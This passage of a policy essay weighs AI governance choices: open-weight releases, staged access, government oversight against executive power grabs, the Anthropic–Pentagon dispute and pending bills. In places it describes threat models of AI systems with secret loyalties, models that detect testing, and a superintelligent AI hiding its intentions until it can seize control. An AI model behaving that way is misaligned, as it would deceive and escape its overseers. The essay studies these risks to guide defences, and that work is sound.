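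The argument that people can already get a capability elsewhere is a good one for any single release, but it becomes dangerous when repeated over a long series. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring the risk a release adds to what people can already obtain, and they consider that risk minimal when the capability is cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they also relay a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound even if each looks acceptable alone. For example, American and Chinese companies could each justify a slightly stronger release by pointing to the other's last one.

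In the legislators' example, restricting release was never worthwhile when foreign models had 80% of the effect anyway. If attackers gain more from release, restriction becomes worthwhile once that share drops below about 77%, so some cooperation from Chinese developers could make the decision depend again on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would be in danger too. Z.ai's help in writing the framework by Tse and colleagues is a hopeful sign, but the framework is voluntary, and a state that wanted a military advantage could ignore it.

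### The danger that drops out of the choice

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for extreme repression of its own people. He writes that it is "irrelevant" to this danger whether such a government's models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and secret police.

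Suppose he learned that the chance of this was 25% rather than 5%. His overall probability of a catastrophe would rise by as much as 20 points. But it would rise by the same amount whether or not American businesses could download Chinese models, so the new estimate wouldn't help him choose between the two policies, just as crux A didn't help with the merger. It would matter a lot for deciding whether to sell China advanced chips, which is why Amodei puts chip controls first.

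He is right about the decision under consideration, which concerned Chinese weights. I would not extend his point to American weights, and his argument doesn't require it. If an American company published the weights of its strongest model, every government could run it the same day and have its own developers build on it. The United States would lose its lead in models and keep only its lead in chips. A legislator who shares Amodei's fear can ignore it when voting on Chinese models, but should consider it if the bill concerns releases by the leading American companies.

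### Between open and closed

Hardly anyone wants the same rule for every model. Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing, including those from start-ups and universities. Tse and colleagues propose only light measures for releases well below the frontier. They cite the International AI Safety Report as finding that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The hard cases are the few models near the frontier, and there are several options for these besides publishing the weights or keeping them closed permanently.

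A safety test before release lets the legislators learn about each model before deciding whether to allow its release. Suppose that, in the first row of their table, a test is right 80% of the time about whether a particular model would help attackers more. Releasing the models that pass and holding back those that fail is worth 0.45 points more than restricting them all. The legislators then need to know how accurate the test is, but not whether AI in general favors attackers or defenders. In the second row the test is worth nothing, since they would allow release whatever the result. That is one reason for Amodei's view that testing would have to be global to be effective.

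The test also has to cover what an attacker could turn the model into. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune a model for harm themselves and measure the worst result. They set lower danger thresholds for open weights than for closed ones. Developers can fully release models in the green zone, which remain acceptable after tampering, but not those in the red zone. For models in the yellow zone between them, developers can offer access through their own servers, give access to vetted researchers or release the model in stages. Such testing is getting harder because frontier models increasingly detect it.

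Z.ai tried a staged release in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them. Thinking Machines, an American developer, sets out a similar plan in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, including support for defenders and research on separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

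A staged release changes the legislators' question from who gains more to how long defenders need. Two weeks looks short, because Epoch AI's researchers were still able to turn Firefox fixes into attacks with GLM-5.3 in October, and most organizations are slower than Mozilla. A six-month stage would help more of them, but nobody can recall weights after release, so the length has to be right the first time.

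Developers could also release most of a model and keep part of it back. Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio have trained models in which selected capabilities sit in separate modules that a developer can withhold, though so far this has worked only in small models. If it also worked at full scale, a company could publish a strong general model and give the virology module only to approved laboratories.

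The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* suggests that in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Those users would keep some of the independence that comes with running a model themselves. But one careless or dishonest user could make the weights public, so the number of users and the quality of their security would become cruxes, much as they are for the number of AI projects.

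Every form of restricted access also needs somebody to decide who gets access. This may be the most important part of the design for a person worried about concentrated power, because an official who can grant access to a newspaper can also refuse it, whereas a person worried about misuse would see it as an administrative detail. Z.ai's restriction ended after two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software, with no end date. A legislator who thinks misuse and the abuse of power are both serious should probably prefer a restriction that expires, even if it has to last much longer than two weeks.

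## Does government oversight reduce the danger or move it?

Government inspectors who can see every AI model and block its release make it harder for a company's executives to seize power. But inspectors usually answer to a head of government, and oversight could give officials broad control over who can use powerful models. An official who can deny a newspaper access to one has that control on a small scale. Whether to give inspectors the job depends partly on whether company leaders or government officials are more likely to seize power illegitimately with the help of AI.

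The forecaster who put the chance of power concentration at 15% attributed ten points to company executives and five to officials. Suppose a bill puts the companies under an agency that answers to the president, which halves the risk from executives and doubles the risk from officials. The total is still 15%, but now five points come from executives and ten from officials. Somebody who measured only the risk from executives would think the bill had worked, because they would miss the increase in risk from officials.

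Now suppose the bill raises the risk from officials by 80% instead of doubling it.

| Before the bill | Executives afterwards | Officials afterwards | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives 10%, officials 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Executives 5%, officials 10% | 2.5% | 18% | 20.5% |

In the second row, the bill still halves the risk from executives but raises the total risk by 5.5 points. Both rows start from a total of 15%, so learning which is right wouldn't change that estimate, but it would change whether legislators should pass the bill. Legislators who think the rows equally likely should reject it, and learning the answer before voting would lower the expected risk by half a point.

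More generally, let $c$ be the risk from executives and $s$ the risk from officials. A bill that removes a share $r$ of the first and increases the second by a share $g$ lowers the total if

$$r\,c > g\,s.$$

Here $r$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 0.8, so the bill helps only if executives are more than 1.6 times as dangerous as officials. Legislators can change $r$ and $g$ by amending the bill, but they can't choose $c$ and $s$. If the agency also had to report to Congress and courts could quickly overturn its orders, the risk from officials might rise by only 10%. The total would then fall to 10.5% in the first case and 13.5% in the second, so the legislators could vote for the bill without knowing who was more dangerous.

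### What executives and officials could each do

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the two groups, but their three mechanisms don't help both equally. An AI workforce loyal to one leader best suits a head of state, who could openly order the AI systems in the army and civil service to obey him personally. In an interview Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Hadshar imagines such a leader cancelling the next election. The leader wouldn't need one AI company to be far ahead, since several equally good ones could sell him the systems. His plan would work because the country's institutions had already weakened and the companies hadn't coordinated to stop him.

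A company executive is best placed to use secret loyalties, because the company controls the training. He could have each model make its successor loyal to him, then wait to use them until the government had bought enough. Exclusive access could help company staff or government officials. Staff use new models before anyone else does, and officials would have the same advantage if they classified a model. 80,000 Hours adds that a company or country far ahead in hacking could take control of military AI built by others.

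It is hard to say whether government officials or AI companies are more likely to try to seize power. Officials already command soldiers, and no AI company does, which is one reason nonplus's forecast assigned most of the risk to heads of government. But 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely decline all the way into dictatorship. Courts and newspapers also have long experience restraining governments but very little restraining AI companies.

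Hadshar doesn't think there is a robust answer about whom to trust. If people had to choose between Google and the US government as dictator of the world, she expects that some would pick Google as the more competent, and others would pick the government because it represents people and faces stronger checks.

The two groups could also merge. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government places AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, Apex steers the council that is supposed to supervise it. Such oversight would make $r$ negative because it would also increase the risk from executives.

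The table gives a rough judgment of how well some safeguards would work against each group. Davidson and colleagues recommend several of them, including the use of multiple military suppliers and the limits on command.

| Safeguard | Against executives | Against officials |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Strong | Partial, since an official may be able to demand loyalty openly |
| Military AI from several suppliers | Strong | Weak if every supplier cooperates |
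| Government power to block a model | Strong | None, and it may help them |
| Limits on how many military AI systems one person commands | Weak | Strong |
| Suppliers' limits on how the state uses their models | None, and they give executives more say | Partial |
| AI that puts the law above anyone's orders | Strong if outsiders can verify it | Strong if outsiders can verify it |
| Good models for legislatures, courts and journalists | Partial | Partial |

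Only the safeguards in the last two rows help about equally against everyone. Even audits have a possible downside, as Hadshar points out. A well-meaning company might secretly build its models so that it could disable them if a government used them to seize power, and auditors would find and remove this protection. That is a poor reason to give up audits, because outsiders couldn't tell a well-meaning company's hidden controls from anyone else's. But the example does show that a safeguard against one group can remove a check on the other.

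### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) began over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the company refused to drop. It had loosened its other terms for national security work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused that term on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

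According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Department's supporters worry about the power of the supplier. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He also doubted that the company would keep its software working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that judges must be able to review national security decisions, but argues that the military can't plan properly if a supplier of critical AI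 reserves control over lawful uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. This argument deserves serious attention from anyone who fears company executives, because a firm that can change how an army's AI behaves has power that voters didn't give it.

The Department's critics worry about the Secretary's power. Anthropic says it has no back door or remote kill switch, and it suggested the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one of two designations. She found it to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the other case, thought Congress had written the law against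 deliberate sabotage, and that it didn't cover a contractor who openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one, against Henderson, to uphold the second designation, which rests on a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motives. They counted training each new version of Claude as a way to do this. They also found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

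The ruling gives the Secretary power over far more companies than Anthropic, since every AI developer trains new versions of its models. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), calls this power over contractors "virtually unchecked" in its petition. The full court is itself a check on that power, and Congress could also narrow the law. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

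These checks are slow, though. A check that arrives months late may be good enough for a commercial dispute, but it wouldn't stop a coup. The same three judges had declined to block the designation in the spring. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement during a war. The majority later excused the Department for acting without advance notice because Anthropic had since had a chance to respond.

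Which side someone should take here depends a good deal on whether she thinks officials or executives are more dangerous. If she thinks officials are, she should want suppliers to be free to refuse, whereas if she thinks executives are, she should want the military not to depend on a company's continuing consent.

The value of one company's freedom to refuse depends on whether other suppliers would agree. Suppose that three companies could provide AI for mass surveillance and that each independently has a 40% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 78%. If fear of the label raises each company's chance to 80%, the chance that at least one agrees rises to 99%. Refusal was a weak check before the ruling unless the companies refused together, and it may be weaker now.

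Congress could avoid most of the choice between the Secretary and the company by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude whatever Congress had forbidden, for every supplier, and no executive would have to decide what the limits are. A president willing to break the law could still ignore those limits, so the AI systems would also have to refuse unlawful orders.

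### The three proposals in Congress

The bills before Congress would give officials more power over AI companies in general. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, and none has passed.

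The next table adds what is specific to each proposal. The last column is a judgment about the design, not a prediction that anyone would abuse it.

| Proposal | Who gains power over whom | Where officials could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator over developers, but without binding federal safety standards | Blocking a disfavoured company's model as "dangerous" |
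| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The regulator over every advanced release, which would need its approval | Delaying approval until a company does a favour |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, officials who may limit how fast capabilities grow, and third parties whom a model's unintended actions harm | Using early knowledge of unreleased models, or applying the speed limit unevenly |

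One argument for these bills is that outsiders can do little while the companies' September commitment is only voluntary. An executive planning a power grab would find it much harder to hide a secret loyalty from evaluators who worked on site. Binding law could also restrain officials, who already intervene without it, as when they forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June. A statute that required them to publish their reasons and evidence might leave them with less discretion than they have today. In that case $g$ would be negative, and the bill would reduce both risks.

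Even supporters of regulation might hesitate after the Anthropic ruling. Congress passed the 2018 law to protect government supply chains, and a Secretary used it against an American company that wouldn't change a contract. Officials might use a law that lets them block "dangerous" models the same way. The regulator would be part of a department whose head the president can fire, so a president who wanted a company to drop its limits on surveillance could have approval of its models delayed.

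This objection applies most strongly to the MONITOR Act, because it requires approval and officials can therefore block a model by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to make a decision to block it, which the company could presumably challenge in court. Legislators could reduce this difference between the acts by treating a model as approved if the regulator hadn't given reasons against it by a deadline. But that would help a company that hid its model's faults until the deadline passed.

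The SAFE AI Act would probably restrain executives most, and its effect on officials varies by provision. Liability gives power to injured people and the courts, and hardly any to the president. A speed limit that also covered government projects would prevent anyone from building a decisive lead, but exempting those projects could give the state that lead. The evaluators would see the best models before the public did. If they reported only to the Commerce Department, its officials would gain something close to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Requiring them to report to Congress as well would make that less likely.

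None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so states could keep restraining the companies even if the federal regulator did nothing. But states would have much less influence over a regulator that abused its power.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, AI would advance as much in that time as it did in three years at the old rate. Even if Congress passed the law early in 2027, most of it would take effect only in the second half of 2028, shortly before the next presidential term. A legislator deciding whether to support the draft therefore needs to estimate how future presidents would use the powers, rather than rely on her opinion of the current one. That estimate is harder to make but less likely to follow party lines.

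### Which route matters most?

Oversight of AI companies mainly addresses deliberate power grabs. Hadshar leaves open how these compare with gradual disempowerment and with the "intelligence curse", the danger that rulers who no longer need their citizens' labour will stop serving them. The term is based on the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or diamonds tend to neglect their people.

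Norway is the usual reason for hope because it has both oil and a healthy democracy. One explanation is that its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, which favours strengthening institutions now. But Hadshar observes that oil provides only about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If that smaller share explains Norway's democracy, its example is little reassurance, because AI might eventually provide nearly all of a government's income. This explanation favours making sure that governments still depend on their citizens for something.

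Hadshar thinks we should be very uncertain about the routes. She and Davidson both take all of them seriously, but he considers power grabs more central than she does. She argues that power grabs might come at the end of a long and messy process, by which time some new organization of humans and AIs could be in charge and plans to protect today's government might be useless. Still, she worries more about people strategically trying to gain power than about impersonal forces, and she expects there to be plenty of such people.

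An answer would usually change where a funder puts her money without making any of her options harmful. Suppose she has one grant to give, puts the total risk at 15%, and isn't sure whether power grabs or the intelligence curse is the larger danger. Audits would remove a tenth of the risk from power grabs, and work to preserve citizens' economic leverage would remove a tenth of the risk from the intelligence curse. Transparency about who is using which AI would remove a twentieth of the risk from every route.

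| Grant | Power grabs 9%, curse 3%, gradual disempowerment 3% | Power grabs 3%, curse 9%, gradual disempowerment 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Citizens' economic leverage | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Transparency | 0.75 points | 0.75 points |

Every figure is positive, so none of the grants does harm under either answer. If she gives the two columns even odds, she should fund transparency, which averages 0.75 points while the other grants average 0.6. Learning the answer first would raise her average to 0.9 points, so it is worth 0.15. Hadshar reasons in roughly the same way. She favours measures that help against several routes, and if she had to pick one area, it would be helping people to understand what is happening.

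The grants' effects stay positive because each grant reduces the risk from at least one route and doesn't increase the risk from any other. The bill described at the start, by contrast, reduced the risk from executives by giving officials more power, which increased the risk from officials. Money spent on audits doesn't help a worker whom AI has replaced, but it doesn't hurt him either.

Some measures that reduce one danger could increase another. Generous state payments would keep people out of poverty after AI takes their jobs, but Hadshar worries that people who depend on the payments would have no way to resist the government. A legislator who mainly fears companies growing too rich might support such payments, while one who mainly fears a government that no longer needs its citizens might want them to own shares in AI instead. Tools that help the public coordinate could also help people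 planning a coup.

The hardest exception is how quickly the government itself should adopt AI. Faster adoption would help if power is drifting towards companies because officials can't keep up with them, but it could also give a head of state a personally loyal AI workforce. Hadshar expects governments to need AI and wants strict rules for buying it, including tests of whether it will obey the law. Slow procurement only partly reassures her, because an army that has hardly used AI will have had little practice in vetting it, and a war or a rival's progress could then push it to buy a great deal at once.

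## When should one wait for an answer, and when act without it?

Legislators usually have to wait for an answer, and meanwhile companies keep training models and publishing weights. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what would be lost by delaying and on whether anyone could reverse the decision if it turned out badly.

Suppose an AI company thinks that releasing a model's weights has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or +1, so if the company had to decide today, it should release. If it could first find out which case it was in, it would release only in the good one, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10, or +7. If the delay reduces that by 2, waiting is still worth +5. Releasing now is better only if the delay reduces it by more than 6.

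Waiting is worth so much here because the company can't take the weights back. If it could withdraw the model after only a tenth of the harm had happened, releasing now would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2, or 6.4. The company would then do better to release the model and watch what happened than to wait for a study. If delay still reduced the value by 2, this would hold whenever the company could withdraw the model before a third of the harm was done.

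### Which choices are hard to undo?

A company that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't take them back after release. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing the risks of open weights.

Closed models are different because both their release and their suspension can be reversed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the June order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a misunderstanding. The Free Press Journal reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and Anthropic began restoring access. The suspension still hurt customers while it lasted.

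Delaying an open release postpones its benefits. Those that Tse and colleagues list include research that requires direct access to a model's parameters, versions for languages that commercial developers neglect, and private use on a hospital's or company's own computers. Open weights also let more people influence how AI develops. People lose little of this if a release is delayed by a few weeks, but they could lose a lot if it is delayed by several years.

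Some of the benefits may never arrive. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that open releases depend on temporary conditions, including overinvestment in AI, light regulation and the prestige of publishing weights. They also depend on OpenAI and Anthropic being ahead, since a Chinese laboratory that overtook them might stop publishing its best models. If these conditions end while a company waits for an answer, it may no longer want to release. In the example, waiting is still better than releasing now unless the chance of the company losing interest is above 57%. A short delay is therefore fairly easy to justify, but a restriction that drives away the people who pay for open models is harder to justify.

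A merged national project would also be hard to undo, particularly if the checks on it failed, because the people running it could then use its AI to prevent a breakup. While the checks held, the legislature could probably break the project up, but would have little reason to. Legislators therefore shouldn't count on being able to reverse a merger if the checks fail.

In the running example, legislators who give the checks (crux B) even odds of holding already prefer many developers, so they can wait without giving up the policy they want. A legislator who is 80% confident in the checks prefers to merge now, because she puts the total risk at 27.8% with a merger and 30% with many developers. If she could learn for certain whether the checks would hold, and merge only if they would, her expected risk would fall to 24.4%. She should therefore wait unless the delay itself adds more than 3.4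 percentage points of risk. The delay could add that much if an intelligence explosion were about to give one company a decisive lead, or if a crisis would force Congress to merge the companies before anyone had designed proper safeguards. She can reduce the second danger by funding the design work now.

Early rules can also be hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society unprotected. An expiry date makes an early rule easier to reverse, but a company then knows how long it has to hold out.

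### Can restrictions wait for the first visible harm?

In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to open weights in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but he wouldn't spend effort on restricting them now. He argues that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but readily accepts drastic measures after one, as it did after 9/11. People who want precautions therefore have limited political capital, and should use it only on dangers for which waiting until the "first foreshock" would be too late.

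An AI takeover might come without a smaller incident first as a warning, because a superintelligent AI that meant to seize control would hide its intentions until it was ready. The alignment research needed to stop it could take years. Alexander thinks criminal hacking with open models is different, because hackers would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

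Bioterrorism worries him more, but he thinks there would probably be a warning there too. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times deadlier, it will make them twice as deadly, which might mean an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. He expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything.

The strongest counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If terrorists make one serious attempt every two years on average, at random times, and AI takes a year to get from one level to the other, the chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning, is 61%. Alexander replies that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. At one attempt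 a year, the chance of no warning would fall to 37%, and at two a year to 14%. These figures are invented, but they show how much his reply depends on the unknown rate of attempts. He adds that hacking alone would probably get the public's attention. That is plausible, but a government alarmed by hacking might improve software security without doing anything about biological risks.

Attribution is also a problem. Tse and colleagues point out that developers of open models can't see how people use them or trace a particular misuse to its source. Investigators might therefore not know that two deaths in an anthrax campaign were due to AI. A ban would also apply only to later releases. People would still have the model that helped with the first attack and any stronger ones published before the ban, and foreign developers could go on publishing. The argument works best if each new model is only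 slightly more dangerous than the last, so that the first attack reveals most of what the published models can do.

Even so, Alexander makes a good case about hacking, where attacks are frequent and the damage is usually visible. His case is weaker for biology. A legislator could follow his advice on hacking and still require developers to filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data, since a wrong guess about biology could kill millions of people.

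Washington's current policy is close to what he recommends. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the testing framework the White House showed to AI companies on 4 August covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Officials may review open models later if their capabilities jump, but that review would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

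By Alexander's own test, measures against concentrated power shouldn't wait, because power grabs are more like AI takeover than like hacking. A chief executive who had trained secret loyalties into military AI would hide them until he could use them. A gradual concentration of power would leave more visible traces, but perhaps nothing dramatic enough to make people react. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar says people may find it hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift of power. Wars and unemployment may distract them, and many of those who could resist may be getting rich.

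### Deciding in advance what would count as an answer

Anyone who plans to wait for a foreshock should say beforehand what would count as one and what they would do then. Otherwise, officials will argue about both during a crisis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry for such plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their triggers for action, the steps they would take and the resources they would commit. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did nothing.

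Mengesha cites experiments with climate games in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it. Published plans could help by showing each company and agency what the others intend to do.

Triggers are hard to set well. If they are too sensitive, false alarms will discredit the scheme, and if they aren't sensitive enough, harm will build up unnoticed. The registry has a further weakness for concentrated power, because the government that received the plans might itself be planning the power grab. A plan for resisting an unlawful order would be safer with a court, or with several institutions at once.

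### Actions that are good whatever the answer

A robust action is good under every plausible answer to the open questions, so nobody has to wait for those answers before taking it. Hadshar and Davidson's main advice in Forethought's note on a single Western project is an example. They would rather improve whichever arrangement arises than push for one project or for several, because they think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

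The legislators' figures fit this advice. A single project carries 5 points more risk on average than many developers, but its risk is 24 points lower if its checks work than if they fail. In the earlier example with many developers, the total risk was 9 points lower if regulation succeeded than if it failed. Work that makes checks or regulation more likely to succeed could therefore matter more than the vote on merging.

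Hadshar and Davidson mention two robust measures: better security for AI systems and reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties. They also suggest measures for each arrangement, such as requiring separate companies to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. These are less robust. Whoever ran the central body would gain power over every company, so the value of the approval requirement depends on whether officials can be trusted.

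Transparency about who uses which AI capabilities helps against most routes to concentrated power. It can expose a company that keeps its best model for its own executives, or a ministry that is replacing its staff with AI loyal to the minister. It would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, and whether there is one project or many. But it could do harm if companies had to report only to the executive branch, since officials would learn about the companies' capabilities while keeping their own use of AI hidden from the public. Detailed technical reports could also help rivals progress faster. A transparency rule should therefore cover government use as well, send reports to Congress, and exclude the methods used to improve models.

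Not every disclosure rule is neutral. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan meant to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. If the plan worked, leading American developers would face less competition, so anyone worried about their power might oppose it. A rule requiring companies to name every model they use, American or Chinese, would be easier to defend as transparency.

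Audits for secret loyalties pass every test except Hadshar's case of the well-meaning company with a hidden off switch. But if a model's loyalties were too subtle for an audit to find, an army might trust the model more because it passed. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing their methods on models in which other researchers have hidden loyalties, and publishing how many they miss.

Hadshar's first choice, helping people understand what is happening, would include public AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting. These tools would do harm if one company built them all and biased them in its own favour. Coordination tools could help plotters too, but the public probably has more to gain, because coordinating is already fairly easy for a small conspiracy and very hard for millions of citizens.

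None of these measures is perfectly robust, but most of their exceptions depend on details that legislators can change, so they are good steps to take while waiting for answers about the merger or open weights. A robust measure isn't necessarily the best one, though, because a measure that does a little good in every case can be worth less than one that does a lot of good in the most likely case.

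### Planning without probabilities

The calculations so far have needed probabilities, such as even odds that the checks on a project would hold. Many analysts think nobody can give meaningful probabilities for questions like this. They have developed methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Military planners and climate researchers use these methods.

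One of these methods is robust decision making. As Mengesha describes it, analysts test each plan across hundreds of plausible futures to see where it fails. They then ask which plans do acceptably well in many futures and what each plan would sacrifice. He argues that the usual approach of predicting first and then acting leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to plans that fail when the forecast is wrong.

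A small version of the method uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. Suppose the legislators can also choose Hadshar and Davidson's limited project, which would do only pre-training and safety testing. Suppose also that its total risk is 26% if the checks hold and 33% if they fail.

| Policy | Risk if checks hold | Risk if checks fail | Largest regret |
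|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers | 30% | 30% | 7 points |
| One full project | 23% | 47% | 17 points |
| Limited project | 26% | 33% | 3 points |

The limited project is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is always within 3 points of the best. Legislators who want to keep their largest regret small should choose it, and they don't need to estimate how likely the checks are to hold.

Somebody who uses probabilities would often also choose the limited project, because it has the lowest expected risk for anyone whose confidence in the checks is between 43% and 82%. Two legislators who are 50% and 80% confident could therefore both vote for it without agreeing on the probability. But a legislator who was 90% confident would prefer the full project, which would have an expected risk of 25.4%, compared with 26.7% for the limited one. The regret method leaves out her confidence, which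 is a mistake if she has good evidence for it.

The method also depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add one in which a race between companies ends in disaster, with a risk of 60% under many developers, 45% under the limited project and 25% under the full project. The largest regrets become 35, 20 and 17 points respectively, so the advice switches to the full project, even if that future is extremely unlikely. Leaving a future out treats it as impossible, so analysts still judge likelihood, though less openly, when they choose which futures to include.

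The two approaches work best together. Testing plans across many futures can show which uncertainties would make a plan fail, including some that nobody had thought of as cruxes. Rough probabilities can then help a funder decide which of those uncertainties to investigate first.

### What the calculations can miss

An answer may not arrive in time. Suppose the company in the opening example loses 2 by waiting but might learn nothing, in which case it releases the weights anyway. Waiting is then better than releasing now only if the chance of getting an answer is above one in three. For a question about checks on people who control superintelligence, the chance may be much lower, since the only conclusive test comes after they have it. Legislators who can't expect an answer should choose on the evidence they have and prefer options they can reverse.

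The best option may also be missing from the list. Critics object that the measures 80,000 Hours suggests don't include a ban on superintelligence until people know how to use it well. Adding one could change which questions matter. If legislators thought an enforceable ban had drawbacks as bad as a 20% risk of catastrophe, they should prefer it to many developers at 30%, and even to one project with working checks at 23%. Learning whether the checks would hold then wouldn't change their choice. They would instead need to know whether governments could enforce the ban and who would control the enforcers. A ban that worked might reduce the risk of both AI takeover and human tyranny, so it should be compared with the other options, though it is a large assumption that governments could enforce it.

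People with something to gain often choose which questions get attention. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that self-interest has kept the debate about open models shallow on all sides. He includes academics like himself, who need open models for their research, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. He thinks the debate neglects who will pay to train open models and how far Chinese laboratories serve their government's industrial policy. Answers to either question could change decisions. For example, a legislator who counts on open models to limit the power of American companies needs to know whether anyone will still be publishing good ones in five years.

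A value-of-information calculation can't account for questions nobody has asked. Funders could pay people with no stake in the outcome to look for missing questions and options, and legislators could ask each side what evidence would change its mind. If a company can't name any such evidence, legislators should suspect that its stated crux isn't the real reason for its position.

Finally, investigating power grabs may make them more likely. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity could give ambitious people ideas, stir up opposition from those who expect to benefit from concentrated power, and start a scramble in which people try to seize power because they think everyone else is about to. The study of institutional checks with 80% accuracy is worth 1.1 points to the legislators. If it also taught potential plotters enough to raise the risk of concentrated power by 1.5 points under either policy,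 the legislators would be better off without it.

Keeping the study secret would reduce that danger but create another, because a few officials would know how the safeguards could fail while the people who depend on them would not. 80,000 Hours suggests choosing work that is hard to misuse, such as developing audits and transparency rules, over writing detailed accounts of how to seize power. It also recommends less provocative language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Researchers studying checks could publish which safeguards need strengthening but share the exact methods of defeating them only with the people repairing the safeguards, including some who don't answer to the head of the project.
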